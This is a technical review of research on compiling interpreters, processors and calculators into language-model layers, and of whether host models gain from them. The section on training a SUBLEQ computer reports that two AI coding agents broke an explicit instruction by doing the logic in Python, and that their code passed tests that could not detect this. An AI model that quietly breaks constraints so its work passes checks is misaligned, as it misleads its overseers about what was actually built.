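The post came without code or weights, but by March 25 Percepta had a public repository, transformer-vm, containing the fast lookup and a compiler that turns programs into weights. Other people had meanwhile started from the description alone. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) reports that a software architect with no background in machine learning and an AI coding agent made a small version in a day and a half. It has 12 instructions and 964 compiled parameters, and it wrote the same trace as a reference interpreter on every test program. With 50,000 stored entries, its fast lookup was 35 times faster than a full scan.

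The post, written in the agent's voice, concludes that Percepta's core claim is "validated", which is too strong. The rebuild confirms that two-number keys can address memory and that compiled layers can run loops and branches. But it does not run WebAssembly, and it did not test the 30,000 tokens per second figure or the Sudoku results. eastlondoner's *WASM Interpreter Transformer* comes closer, with a hand-compiled network that executes WebAssembly. A related model on the same site, also called *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, has 258,000 parameters. It needs its own code for the forward pass because some of its heads copy from a single position and others compute sums, and standard software for running language models supports neither kind.

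Readers also questioned what the demonstrations had to do with language models. In the Hacker News discussion *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference* (u1hcw9nx, 2026), skybrian asked whether the network could read and write English or was "just a weird program interpreter", and D-Machine could not see how it would work as a language model. No one who identified themselves as from Percepta answered. Tzamos's post supports their doubts, since it lists pairing the fast network with "a slower, more general model" among future possibilities.

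Joining the two by training would not be straightforward. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights according to how small changes in them affect the error. As yorwba pointed out in the same discussion, a head that copies only from its best match provides no such information about its keys and queries, because a small change to them usually leaves the same match on top. Tzamos suggests blending the few best matches instead, which would keep most of the speed, but reports no training experiment with this method. A builder could also keep the interpreter fixed and train only its connections to the host, though this leaves open how the host should phrase a request and read the answer.

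### A computer found by training

The weights of all these machines were constructed rather than learned. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who worked on the 2023 design, wanted to know whether training alone could find such weights. His *Can You Train a Computer?* describes a standard transformer with six layers and 4.9 million parameters that learned to execute SUBLEQ. Its memory has 32 cells, as many as the first electronic stored-program computer had in 1948, and each cell holds a number from −128 to 127. Each training example gave the machine's state before and after a single instruction.

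Only two of the 33 positions in the input normally change in a step, so a model that copied everything would get about 94% of positions right. To discourage copying, training gave the changing positions 100 times as much weight. The trained model made no mistakes on about 3,700 new single steps. It also ran programs for Fibonacci numbers, multiplication, division and square roots, and got more than 99.5% of about 800 runs right. Computing the square root of 100 took 61 correct steps in a row.

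The long runs are better evidence than the single steps. An error rate of 0.02% per step would go unnoticed in 3,700 steps about half the time, but it would spoil about 1.2% of runs as long as the one that computes the square root of 100. The programs were "not seen in training" only in the sense that the model never trained on a complete run of any program. Its training data did include individual steps from multiplication programs. The results hold only for this small memory and this range of numbers.

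Nearly all the remaining errors were copying errors, in which the model dropped one of the roughly 30 values that should have stayed the same. The Austegard project had the opposite problem when it tried to train its machine instead of compiling it. Its model learned to fetch both operands but not to add them, and at best produced 39 perfect traces out of 50. The setups differ too much to say why the two models failed differently, but neither has the guarantee that compilation provides.

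Papailiopoulos gave the task to two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, instead of writing the training code himself. He told them not to program the SUBLEQ logic into the forward pass, but they could either train the weights or set them by hand. Both tried training first, and when it failed, both broke the rule. Codex kept a transformer but surrounded it with ordinary Python code that fetched the operands beforehand, rounded the results and decided when to jump. This hybrid passed the tests. Claude Code replaced the standard attention formula and did the subtraction in plain Python. When Papailiopoulos asked whether this was a real transformer, Claude Code said it was not, and then built a legitimate hand-coded version with four layers.

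The trained model came from a second round, in which Papailiopoulos gave Claude Code much more help. He suggested splitting numbers into bytes, which cut the vocabulary from about 65,000 tokens to 256, and he considers this perhaps the most important reason for the success. Codex received mostly encouragement and was working with much larger numbers, so he rejects any ranking of the two agents. He discovered the cheating by examining the code and questioning the agents, and this is the useful part for grafting research. The test programs could not reveal it because they checked only the machine's final state, which is also correct when Python does the subtraction.

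### What is missing for a gain in a language model

These machines show that a few transformer layers, run repeatedly, can execute general programs within the limits of their memory. A builder who wants to put a procedure into a model therefore need not worry that the layers are incapable of running it.

None of the experiments included a host language model, so they could not measure whether one improves over its unmodified version. In the Sudoku demonstrations, the transformer carried out a solving method that a person had already written in C, as any computer would have. For a host to gain a capability, it would have to recognize a problem in ordinary text, pass the right numbers and program to the looped transformer, wait while it runs, and use the result in its answer.

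The loops also fit badly into a host model. Giannou's and Turkcan's designs let every position read every other and rewrite stored values, while positions in a language model can't read later ones or change earlier ones. Percepta's trace follows that order, but the attention heads in its design work differently from those of existing models, and a long execution would fill the host's text with machine tokens. Developers have nevertheless begun to merge processors with chat models. Willison (2026) describes a processor that runs Nintendo games, very slowly, inside Qwen3.5-4B.

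## Processors and small models compiled into added layers

The Nintendo processor inside Qwen3.5-4B copies a design that Agrawal (2026) had published a week earlier in *Qwenputer*. Agrawal compiled a complete 32-bit processor into 11 new layers and placed them in front of the host model's original 32. The host keeps its original weights. When a calculation comes up, the new layers carry it out and the host continues from the result. Two other systems use the same arrangement to run a small story-writing model inside a larger chat model. QwenPU runs the small model as a program on the processor, and LM² compiles it directly into layers.

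### Memory that a language model can overwrite

Qwen3.5 has a component that can supply the rewritable memory on which looped machines such as Turkcan's depend. Three out of four of its attention layers use Gated DeltaNet, in which each head keeps a matrix S of fixed size and updates it at every token. The head first shrinks the whole matrix by a decay factor g between 0 and 1. It then moves the value stored under a key k towards a new value v:

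S′ = g · S

S(new) = S′ + β · kᵀ(v − kS′)

Here k and v are row vectors, and the write strength β sets how far the stored value moves. In ordinary use, old contents fade and blend with new ones. Agrawal's compiler sets g and β to 1 and uses one-hot keys, so each key selects exactly one row. If that row holds 13 and the head writes 8, the row becomes 13 + (8 − 13) = 8, and the other rows don't change. With β = 0.5 the row would become 10.5, and with g = 0.9 a stored 13 would shrink to about 4.5 after ten tokens.

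The matrix then works like a computer's memory, with one row per address, and it stays the same size however long the conversation gets. Agrawal credits Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber with showing in 2021 that this kind of update acts as an associative memory, and claims that only the exact addressing inside a production model is new.

### A processor that answers tool calls

The processor in the new layers follows RV32IM, a standard RISC-V instruction set that includes multiplication and division, and has an extra unit for very large numbers. It executes each instruction by generating a few special tokens. One identifies the memory row to write, another carries the value, and a third ends the instruction. According to Agrawal, the processor passes the official RISC-V tests and has run 18 million instructions without an error. If errors occurred at random, on average once in six million instructions,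 a run of that length would have had about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

During its original training, Qwen3.5-4B learned to write tool calls, which are fixed-format requests that outside software normally executes. Agrawal reuses this format, so Qwen needs no further training. Qwen writes a request, the added layers run the calculation and write the result where a tool's reply would normally appear, and Qwen reads it and answers the user.

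Agrawal describes this as working "without any external runtime or tool usage whatsoever". That is true of the arithmetic, but the processor runs only with an outside driver program called RvChat, according to a summary on a Korean developer forum, PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026). RvChat loads the processor's basic software into the DeltaNet memory and keeps the processor's tokens away from Qwen's layers.

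Agrawal compared Qwenputer with the unmodified host and with the host using an ordinary Python tool, on arithmetic questions from DeepMind. Each set has 40 questions, as PyTorchKR notes, so the published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Question set | Host alone | Qwenputer | Host with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of large numbers | 29 | 39 | 38 |
| Multiplication of large numbers | 22 | 39 | 40 |
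| Longer chains of both | 36 | 40 | 39 |

Qwenputer's and the Python tool's scores differ by one question per set, which is too few to rank them. Qwenputer improves greatly on the host alone in multiplication, but how much of that counts as capability gain depends on how much room the unmodified host had to write out its working. Since the processor seems reliable, Qwenputer's two mistakes probably arose where the host wrote the request or copied the result. Agrawal's chart also shows 100% on NUPA, another arithmetic test, but PyTorchKR attributes that score to an earlier version with a much simpler processor.

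The model card, divagr1925's *Qwen3.5-4B-Qwenputer*, lists 9 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the host model. The checkpoint, which holds all the weights, is 18.8 GB. The model can run compiled C programs, including the game Doom, though Tom's Hardware's *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights* describes the game as very slow. The same DeltaNet memory also holds a small file system for up to 512 files, which remain after a conversation ends if the user saves the state.

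Drew Breunig had the AI model Opus 5.5 read Agrawal's post and code and then build *nesformer*, the Nintendo processor. Willison reports that Opus found and used a 15-year-old collection of tests for that processor. Breunig's project is evidence that other people can reuse the compilation method for another instruction set, but it did not repeat Agrawal's arithmetic tests.

### The cost of running a model as a program

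A processor can run any program that fits into its memory, including another language model. Agrawal gave QwenPU a vector unit, which processes several numbers with one instruction, and used it to run stories260K. This tiny model has 260,000 weights and writes children's stories. Chawla and Dhiman cite a figure of about 53,000 host tokens per story token. A story token averages 2.11 characters, so one character takes about 25,000 host tokens and a 300-character story about 7.5 million. They estimate that the host performs only about six of the small model's weight operations per host token.

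Chawla and Dhiman built LM² so that one forward pass can produce a whole character. Its added layers perform the calculations of a small story-generating model directly, instead of executing a program that performs them. An ordinary trained network would exceed the limits of bfloat16, so they designed and trained a new one that stays within them. LM² is a compiled module only in a loose sense, because training produced the small model's weights and the compiler just translated them.

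### Training a story generator that can be compiled

The generator in the main version of LM² predicts the next character, from an alphabet of 64, using the last 16 characters and eight characters retrieved from memory. Each neuron in the first layer looks up an integer from −7 to 7 for each of these 24 inputs, adds the integers, and applies the threshold step to the sum. The sum always lies between −168 and 168, well within the limit for exactness. The later layers use only the weights −1, 0 and 1.

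Rounded weights provide as little useful signal for gradient descent as Percepta's best-match heads do. Chawla and Dhiman used a common workaround, computing the output with the rounded weights but calculating the corrections as if there were no rounding. Training on 50 million characters of simple stories took 73 minutes on one graphics card.

The memory compensates for the short window. It has eight parts, each of which uses one context length between 2 and 12 characters and records which character last followed each context. After "Lily" appears once, the part for three-character contexts stores "y" under "Lil" and can retrieve it hundreds of characters later. Each part has only 2,048 slots, so one context sometimes overwrites another's entry. In short training runs, the memory lowered the prediction loss from 1.379 to 1.274 bits per character.

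Chawla and Dhiman then exported the trained network as the fixed integer program they use as their reference for exactness. The conversion did not measurably harm prediction, as both versions ranked the right character first 76.0% of the time.

The reference also specifies how the generator chooses among likely characters. When it always took the most likely one, 64% of 16-character stretches in sample stories had occurred earlier in the same story. Language models usually prevent this by choosing randomly, which would make an exact comparison difficult. LM² instead adds numbers from a fixed table to the scores, which cut the repeated share to 4%. The table repeats every 128 characters, so the choices only imitate randomness.

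### Forty new layers and a silent host

Compilation turns the integer program into 40 layers that come before the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. DeltaNet state holds the recent characters and the memory tables, as in Qwenputer, and each hidden layer of the generator becomes one block of MLP neurons. To choose a character, the circuit compares the two scores in each of the 2,016 possible pairs of characters and takes the character that wins every comparison.

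Chawla and Dhiman made room for the circuit by widening the residual stream from 1,024 numbers to 5,632. They filled the new parts of Qwen's matrices with zeros so that Qwen's original computation doesn't use the added numbers. Each layer's normalization divides the stream by its root mean square, which the 4,608 extra zeros reduce by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.35. Rescaling the normalization weights cancels this effect.

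LM² gives story characters their own tokens, separate from Qwen's ordinary vocabulary. On ordinary text, every part of the circuit outputs zero and Qwen works as before. On a story character, the circuit writes a code for the next character and sets a flag that mutes Qwen's layers, so they add nothing to the residual stream and don't change their DeltaNet state. LM² does this muting in the weights, whereas Qwenputer relies on its driver to keep the processor's tokens out of the host's layers.

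An outside program still controls when the circuit runs. It prompts Qwen to judge whether the user's message requests a story, then compares Qwen's scores for "yes" and "no". If "yes" scores higher, the program has Qwen begin a tool call and write the opening sentence, and the circuit continues from there.

### What Chawla and Dhiman measured

The merged model generated the same characters as the integer reference in every run checked. Each run was 300 characters long, and some started fresh while others followed a conversation. This agreement is good evidence that the compiler made no gross mistake, though the runs cover only a few of the sequences the generator could produce.

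To test whether the graft disturbs ordinary conversation, they compared the next-token probabilities of the merged and unmodified hosts on 16 prompts. The mean Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.000665. The merged host wrote the same 32-token continuation as the original on 15 prompts. A second version with Qwen3.5-4B as host had a similar divergence, 0.00069, but its continuations matched on only 11 prompts. Rounding errors probably caused the differences, since they can change a continuation wherever two tokens have almost equal scores.

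Qwen3.5-0.8B routed 56 of 60 messages correctly. It sent all 30 story requests to the generator, but also four other messages, which asked for a haiku, a limerick, some history of the Eiffel Tower, and an answer about a story the user had read. The 4B host routed all 60 correctly.

LM² needs one host token per character where QwenPU needs about 25,000, but this ratio is a poor measure of speed because the two systems do very different amounts of work per token. Chawla and Dhiman give a rate only for their own system, which writes 85 to 90 characters per second when the software skips Qwen's layers during a story. An earlier version that ran every layer wrote about 7 per second.

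The LM² generator also did worse than stories260K on the one measure available for both. On 2,000 unseen stories, it needed 1.145 bits per character, while stories260K needed 0.894. This means stories260K gave each correct character about 19% more probability on average, with less than a twentieth as many weights. The stories260K figure is for its original 32-bit version, but QwenPU runs it with 4-bit weights, so the true gap may be smaller. The LM² generator loses track of the characters in its stories within a few sentences.

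The merged checkpoint takes up 18.1 GB, while 0.8 billion weights in the same format would take up roughly 1.6 GB. It is smaller than QwenPU's 26.7 GB checkpoint only because the host is smaller. With the 4B host, LM² grows to about 56 GB. Chawla and Dhiman provide their code only on request, so outsiders cannot easily repeat these measurements.

### What the host gains

The LM² checkpoint can run this story generator, which the original could not. That is a new function, but there is no evidence of a capability gain, because Qwen3.5-0.8B can already write stories and Chawla and Dhiman did not compare its stories with the generator's. The host contributes only the yes-or-no score and the opening sentence, and skipping its layers for the rest of the story does not change the text. In effect, the checkpoint holds two models, and an outside program switches between them.

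Qwenputer comes closer to a capability gain, because the added layers do arithmetic that the host often gets wrong, and the host reads the result. But the host only writes a request and uses the reply, which it could already do with Python. The questions with longer chains of operations don't show whether the host can reason with the result, because it could send a whole chain to the processor in one request and copy the reply.

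A better test would make the module's result an intermediate step. Suppose a factory packs 4,871 crates with 3,296 parts each and fills three trucks with 5,000,000 parts each, and the question is how many parts remain. The module computes only the product, 16,054,816, so the host has to subtract 15,000,000 itself. The experimenter then alters the module so that it returns 7 too many. If the host's answer changes from 1,054,816 to 1,054,823, the host is using the module's result in its subtraction. If the answer stays the same, the number came from somewhere else. Repeating the questions with the product supplied as ordinary text would measure how well the host subtracts when it certainly has the number.

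For LM², the equivalent is a question about a story the circuit has just written. In the published demonstration, a story begins with a little dog named Barnaby, who then "wanted to find a new toy in his mouth". The question should be about the toy rather than the dog's name, because Qwen writes the opening sentence itself. The experimenter should change the toy to a hat in some runs to rule out a lucky guess. The outside program must also not paste the story back into the conversation as ordinary text. Even while muted, Qwen's attention layers store an entry for every story character, but the entries may hold nothing about the story. None of the four messages in the demonstration contains a question about a story the circuit wrote.

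## Compiled modules chosen by a learned gate

Qwenputer and LM² both need an outside program to decide when their added layers run. In 2023, Weng and colleagues tried to put this decision inside the model with Neural Comprehension, the first sustained attempt to join compiled networks to pretrained language models. They published the final version in 2024. A gate chooses between the host model and the compiled networks at every token, and the two exchange their outputs as text, much as in Qwenputer.

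### The compiled networks

Weng and colleagues wrote RASP programs for six tasks, and Tracr compiled each program into the weights of a separate network. The tasks are addition, subtraction, reversing a word, copying a word, finding a word's last letter, and parity, which is ALTA's task of determining whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd or even number of ones.

Since attention can only average, the parity program first multiplies each digit by the length of the string, so the average equals the number of ones. The string 1011 becomes 4, 0, 4, 4, with an average of 3. Neurons then map 3 to an output of 1 because 3 is odd.

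Addition takes two networks. The first, with seven layers and 51.8 million parameters, lines up the two numbers and adds each column. The second, described in the *Model card for CoNN Add Carry*, has three layers and 117,000 parameters and handles the carries. The system runs the second network once for every character in the problem, so carries can travel across any number of columns. The input can have at most 40 characters, enough for a 20-digit number plus a 19-digit one. Subtraction works the same way, with borrows instead of carries, provided the first number is larger.

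Writing such programs by hand is slow, so Weng and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write them from a description and some examples. It produced a correct parity program in 8 of 20 attempts, but no correct program for addition or subtraction, each of which took a trained engineer 48 hours. Their toolkit keeps only the programs that give the right output on the user's examples. For parity, only five of the ten networks that passed this check with one example were correct, but all ten that passed with two examples were correct.

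### One sum from prompt to answer

Suppose the prompt shows a few solved sums and ends with 478+325. The first addition network finds the plus sign, shifts 478 to the right until it lines up with 325, fills the empty places with zeros and adds the columns. In each round, the carry network subtracts 10 from every column above 9 and adds 1 to the column on its left:

| Stage | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
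|---|---|---|---|
| Column sums | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| After round 1 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| After round 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The problem has seven characters, so five more rounds follow, but they change nothing. The network now holds 803. To choose each token of the answer, the system joins the host's output and the module's output into one list and takes the largest entry:

next token = argmax (H_L, β · H_C)

H_L contains the host's score for every token in its vocabulary, each between 0 and 1. H_C contains a 1 for the module's output token and a 0 for its other tokens. The gate β is either 0 or 1. When β is 0, all the module's entries are 0 and the host's highest-scoring token is selected. When β is 1, the module's token scores exactly 1, higher than any host score can be. If the host gives "7" a score of 0.97 and the module outputs "8", the answer begins with 8. The gate does not account for the host's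 confidence, so opening it at the wrong time would overwrite even a correct token.

The paper is less clear about how the system sets β. Weng and colleagues write that predefined compiled networks do the gating and act when an operation requires a rule, but they describe no training of β itself. In their example code, the host and the parity network remain separate models with separate tokenizers, and a wrapper written for the coin-flip task combines them. The system mainly learns how to write the request. Fine-tuning, or a few examples in the prompt, teaches the host to produce text that a module can complete, such as a row of digits followed by an arrow.

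For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, even the gate was simulated, because OpenAI offered these models only through an online interface and outsiders could not attach a network to them. Weng and colleagues took the returned text, corrected it from left to right with the compiled networks, deleted everything after the correction, and sent the result back for the model to continue.

### Problems without any language

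The first experiments posed parity, reversal, addition and subtraction problems as bare strings. Weng and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a family of Google models with 60 to 770 million parameters, on 99,000 problems of each length from 10 to 20. They tested on 1,000 problems of each length from 1 to 40, though their appendix gives a range of 3 to 30 for addition. The length of a sum includes both numbers and the plus sign, so the training sums ranged from a five-digit number plus a four-digit number to a ten-digit number plus a nine-digit number. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eight solved problems instead of fine-tuning them.

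The fine-tuned T5 did best within its training range and worse on both shorter and longer problems. Raising the number of training examples from 1 million to 15 million barely improved T5-large outside that range. The prompted GPT models did well on short problems but had trouble beyond length 10. One of the eight solved subtractions in the published prompt is wrong, which may have lowered the GPT models' accuracy. GPT-3.5 did better on long problems when it wrote out intermediate steps, but this took much more text. Neural Comprehension was close to perfect throughout.

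We learn almost nothing about the host from this last result, because the problem already has the form the compiled program expects and the module produces the complete answer. The score would be the same without T5. The experiment mainly confirms that the programs are correct and that their compiled versions work on inputs of up to 40 characters, the most they accept.

### Coin flips and last letters

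Two other tasks begin with English sentences. In one, a coin starts heads up, several people flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. If Devin, James and Kenneth flip it and Maxwell does not, the host writes 1011, and the parity network appends a 1, which stands for "no". In the other task, the model joins the last letters of several names. For "Elias Earnest Milton", the host names each word in turn, a network supplies s, t and n, and the answer is "stn".

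Weng and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on 1,500 examples of each task and tested it on 300 others. The version with compiled networks almost always did better than ordinary fine-tuning and learned in fewer steps. According to both task descriptions, the training and test examples contain two to four flips or names, so these experiments do not test length generalization.

The host model has to interpret the text, since the parity network cannot process a sentence like "Maxwell does not flip the coin". The module's part in the coin-flip task is very small, because there are only 28 strings of two to four zeros and ones, and a model could memorize the parity of each. The experiment shows that T5 does not need to learn the parity rule when it has the module, but not that T5 would have been unable to learn it.

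### Word problems

The arithmetic module can help with a word problem only if the host chooses the right calculation but makes a mistake in carrying it out. This seldom happened on standard tests. On AddSub, a set of 395 short addition and subtraction problems, the modules raised GPT-3's score from 57.22% to 60.25%, or 12 more problems, but GPT-3.5 stayed at 82.78%. On the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a harder test of school mathematics, the three sizes of T5 solved one, one and two more problems with the modules. No T5 model solved more than about 4% with or without them, so choosing the calculation was probably the main obstacle.

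Longer numbers leave more for a module to correct. Weng and colleagues rewrote AddSub problems with numbers of up to 20 digits. Chain of thought alone did poorly as the numbers grew, and adding the modules improved results considerably. They also tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B and GLM-130B on parts of GSM8K-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. One of their comparisons was PAL (program-aided language models), in which the host writes Python code and an interpreter runs it. These are the average shares of problems solved:

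| Problems | Chain of thought | PAL | Neural Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only addition | 18.8% | 20.8% | 21.2% |
| Only subtraction | 12.0% | 14.1% | 15.6% |
| Both | 9.3% | 14.8% | 22.2% |

The paper does not state how many problems each row contains, but all but one of the individual scores fit row sizes of 16, 111 and 18. The exception is GLM-130B's 7.2% on addition, which is not a possible score on 16 problems. If it should be 6.3%, or one problem, Neural Comprehension and PAL tie in that row. Across the three models and three rows, Neural Comprehension would then have succeeded on 74 of 435 attempts, PAL on 65 and chain of thought on 54. The gain over chain of thought is plausible, but a lead of nine over PAL is weak evidence for the paper's claim to outperform tools.

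The host still has to choose the right operation, and in one printed example it does not. Joan and Jessica have each found a 17-digit number of seashells, and the question is how many they found together. The host writes that Joan gave some shells away, and subtracts. The correct sum is 104,018,311,767,521,209. The printed answer is 2691437972624878, which is wrong even as a subtraction because its last digit is missing, possibly through a printing error. Even a perfect subtraction network would have given a wrong answer, because the question called for addition.

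### Does the host work with the result?

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024), in *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries*, object that this design "has a basic calculator directly output the answer as a series of tokens". They argue that this limits the design to very simple problems and prevents it from combining procedures or being trained for new tasks. They propose letting an intermediate layer of Llama 3 operate a built-in computer instead. Their criticism also raises the question of whether the host model uses a result that a module has already written for it.

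The answer differs by task:

| Task | What the host writes | What the module supplies | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare addition | Nothing | The whole answer | Nothing |
| Coin flips | A digit for each person | The parity | Nothing |
| Last letters | Each name in turn | Its last letter | Join the letters |
| Word problem | The operation and the numbers | The result | Any further steps |

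The objection is right for bare addition. On coin flips, the module does build on the host's work, but the host doesn't use the module's output, because the task ends once the module writes its digit. Joining the last letters would require the host to use the module's output, unless the copy network joins them.

Word problems that need both addition and subtraction are the best test in the paper. For example, someone has 4,871 shells, finds 3,296 more and gives away 2,500. The host writes the addition, the module supplies 8,167, and the host has to copy that number into a subtraction. On the 18 problems of this kind, the three models together succeeded in 5 of 54 attempts with chain of thought and 12 with the modules. So the hosts probably carried results forward in some cases, although seven extra solutions are few, and some may have come from correcting only the last step.

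The design can combine procedures through the text, one written result at a time, so Saldyt and Kambhampati go too far if they mean that it cannot combine them at all. However, each result must be written out before another module or the host can use it. The limit to very simple problems comes partly from the modules that Weng and colleagues chose to build, since any compiled program that turns one string into another could replace the adder.

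Replacing the modules with an outside script is a stricter test. A module receives and returns characters, and never reads the host's residual stream. If a few lines of Python supplied the same characters at the same moment, the host would continue in the same way. Every accuracy in the paper would stay the same, including those on word problems where the host uses the result. The experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were already close to this arrangement, because the corrections came from outside the model. The whole system gains exact addition, but the host plays the same role as it would with an ordinary tool.

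### The case for keeping everything in a network

One of Weng and colleagues' two main reasons for preferring a compiled network to a script is that a network is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it, which they can't do with a Python interpreter. A builder could therefore train the host on final answers alone, and the host would learn from its mistakes what to send to the module. Weng and colleagues expect this to help most when a model adapts to new tasks or receives only occasional feedback. Saldyt and Kambhampati value differentiability for much the same reason, but caution that it does not guarantee that a model will learn to use its tools correctly.

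In Neural Comprehension as described, the advantage is hard to obtain. Suppose the host should write 1011 for a coin-flip problem but writes 1001, so the parity network returns 0 instead of 1. Training should make the host more likely to write 1 as the third digit. But a slightly higher score for that digit leaves the host's choice unchanged, so training gets no signal, just as with Percepta's best-match heads. The gate's formula causes the same problem at the module's output because it also picks the largest entry. A builder could send the module the host's scores instead of finished digits, but the compiled parity program expects exact zeros and ones. The paper presents a formula that assigns each error to the host or the module, whichever produced the token. This explains why the host no longer has to learn the arithmetic, but no experiment in the paper isolates the benefit of sending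 an error back through a module.

The other reason is that the system needs neither an interpreter nor a host model that can write code. This is an advantage over PAL, which depends on valid programs, and it made the method usable with T5-small, which has 60 million parameters. It is a weaker reason to prefer the method over a simple script that detects "478+325=" and fills in the answer, since the script would not require the host to write code either.

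In speed tests on a graphics card, the compiled networks also added just 1% to 3% to T5's running time on coin flips and last letters. But these tests used only small modules, and the first addition network alone has almost as many parameters as T5-small.

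## Calculators driven by the model's internal state

In Neural Comprehension, a calculation starts only after the host has written the problem in a form that a compiled network can complete. The host's activations, the vectors in its residual stream, may contain information that the text leaves out. For example, "She had 13 apples and ate two, so now she has" doesn't name an operation, but a model that continues it correctly must somehow represent that a subtraction comes next. Three projects use activations like these to drive a calculator, partly for speed. Models that write out their reasoning can use 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on one calculation, according to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*.

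*OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues, 2024) connects Llama 3 to OccamNet, a small network whose units are mathematical functions. *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) adds an Integrated Gated Calculator to Llama 3.1 8B. *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2024), a revised version of the paper that criticized Neural Comprehension, gives Llama 3.2 a differentiable computer with registers, memory and a library of compiled routines. Only this third calculator is compiled in the strict sense. The other two consist of ordinary mathematical functions that software runs alongside the language model's layers.

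All three designs keep the calculation fixed and train at least some of the connections around it:

| Part | OccamLLM | IGC | Differentiable computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Fixed | Fixed | Trained |
| Reading the operands | Fixed parser, from the text | Trained, from activations after layer 1 | Trained, from activations before the last layer |
| Choosing the operation | Trained, from activations of all layers | Trained, from activations after layer 1 | Trained, from activations before the last layer |
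| Calculating | Fixed functions | Fixed integer arithmetic | Fixed tables and programs |
| Returning the result | Trained switch puts the number into the text | Trained gates add it to later activations | Trained output layer gives the final answer |

### Reading the operands

OccamLLM uses the model's activations only to choose the operation. An ordinary text parser takes the most recent numbers in the text as the operands. If the text ends with "21 (working games) × 73.57 (price per game) =", the parser passes on 21 and 73.57. The parser does not misread digits, but it would pick the wrong number if an unrelated number, such as a date, came between the operands and the answer.

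IGC reads the digits from activations. It runs once, where the user's message ends and the host's reply begins. For "What is 324 times 87332?", an attention mechanism searches the message and fills a row of slots for each operand, giving every slot a probability for each digit. Llama 3.1 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 87332 becomes 873 and 32. Dietz and Klakow therefore fill the slots from the left and put a placeholder in the unused ones, so that the fourth digit from the left always comes from the second token. When they aligned numbers on the units digit instead, the slot for each digit depended on the length of the number, and training often failed.

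The published version of IGC reads from the host model after layer 1, because early layers gave the best results of the several tried. At that depth the host has done little more than look up its tokens. This makes digits easy to copy, but IGC probably benefits little from the host's understanding of a sentence, most of which has to develop in later layers.

Saldyt and Kambhampati instead run all but the last layer of the host and read a single vector, which has 2,048 numbers in the 1B version. Trained connections convert this vector into the computer's starting state, where each operand is a one-hot code with 128 or 256 possible values. The vector has to contain the whole request, whether that is two small numbers or a string of twelve letters.

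### Choosing the operation

At every token, OccamLLM's decoder combines the host model's activations from all layers and converts them into weights for OccamNet. These weights assign a probability to each function: the four basic operations, powers, square roots, logarithms, exponentials, sines and cosines. At inference, the system applies the most probable function.

Dugan and colleagues trained this decoder on answers, without labeling the operations. During training, the system samples functions and checks which of them produce the right answer. The loss is

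L = −Σ R(f) log p(f) / Σ R(f)

where the sums run over the sampled functions f, p(f) is the probability that the decoder gives to f, and R(f) is 1 if f produces the right answer and 0 otherwise. If the numbers are 6 and 7 and the answer is 13, only addition earns a reward. The loss reduces to −log p(addition), which falls as the decoder makes addition more probable.

Trial and error works here because, with two input numbers and allowing for their order, there are only about 30 functions for OccamNet to choose from. The fixed parser supplies the operands, so the decoder doesn't have to find them by trial too, which for two seven-digit numbers would mean searching about 10¹⁴ pairs.

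Dietz and Klakow instead train the reading part directly on labels for the correct operands and operator, because no gradient passes through their calculator. A script can extract these labels from simple problem templates. During training, they also feed the correct result into the output part so that it can learn before the reading part becomes reliable.

Saldyt and Kambhampati make the calculator itself differentiable, so that training on answers can correct the operands too. Their calculator is a lookup table that accepts probabilities. For addition, the probability of the result k is

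r(k) = Σ T(i, j, k) · u(i) · v(j)

where the sum runs over all pairs of numbers i and j, u and v are the probabilities of the two operands, and T(i, j, k) is 1 if i + j = k and 0 otherwise. Suppose the problem is 5 + 3, and the host reads the 3 correctly but gives the first operand a 70% chance of being 4 and a 30% chance of being 5. The table returns 7 with a probability of 70% and 8 with 30%. Since the right answer is 8, training raises the probability of 5. Neural Comprehension, whose host sends finished digits, gets no such correction. Operations work the same way: every routine in the library runs, and the system weights their results by the probability of each routine.

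The tables grow with the cube of the range of numbers. A table for one operation needs about 2 million entries for numbers below 128 and more than a billion for numbers below 1,024. Addition circuits built from logic gates need far less space and can handle longer numbers, but they were harder to train with in small trial networks. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest training with a table and then replacing it with a circuit or an ordinary calculator. The replacement would handle larger numbers, but the host would still have learned to encode only the numbers it saw in training.

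### Returning the result

OccamLLM returns its result as text. At each token, a trained switch outputs a value between 0 and 1. If the value is above 0.5, the system writes OccamNet's number instead of the host's next token. This has much the same effect as the gate in Neural Comprehension. The host sometimes added extra digits to a complete number, so Dugan and colleagues append two line breaks and a period to every computed number.

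IGC returns its result as activations, by adding a vector to each token of the reply. A gate scales this vector and can learn to stay near zero when no arithmetic is needed. The host's later layers turn the vectors into digits. In principle, those layers could use the product of 324 and 87332 in another step without the model first generating it as text. No experiment tests this, since the answer to every problem is the result itself.

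In Saldyt and Kambhampati's experiments, a trained output layer converts the result into the final answer, such as an integer or a sorted string, without returning it to the host. Their objection to Neural Comprehension therefore applies to their own experiments. They mention placing the computer in the middle layers as future work, because it would make combining routines easier.

### Scores on bare expressions

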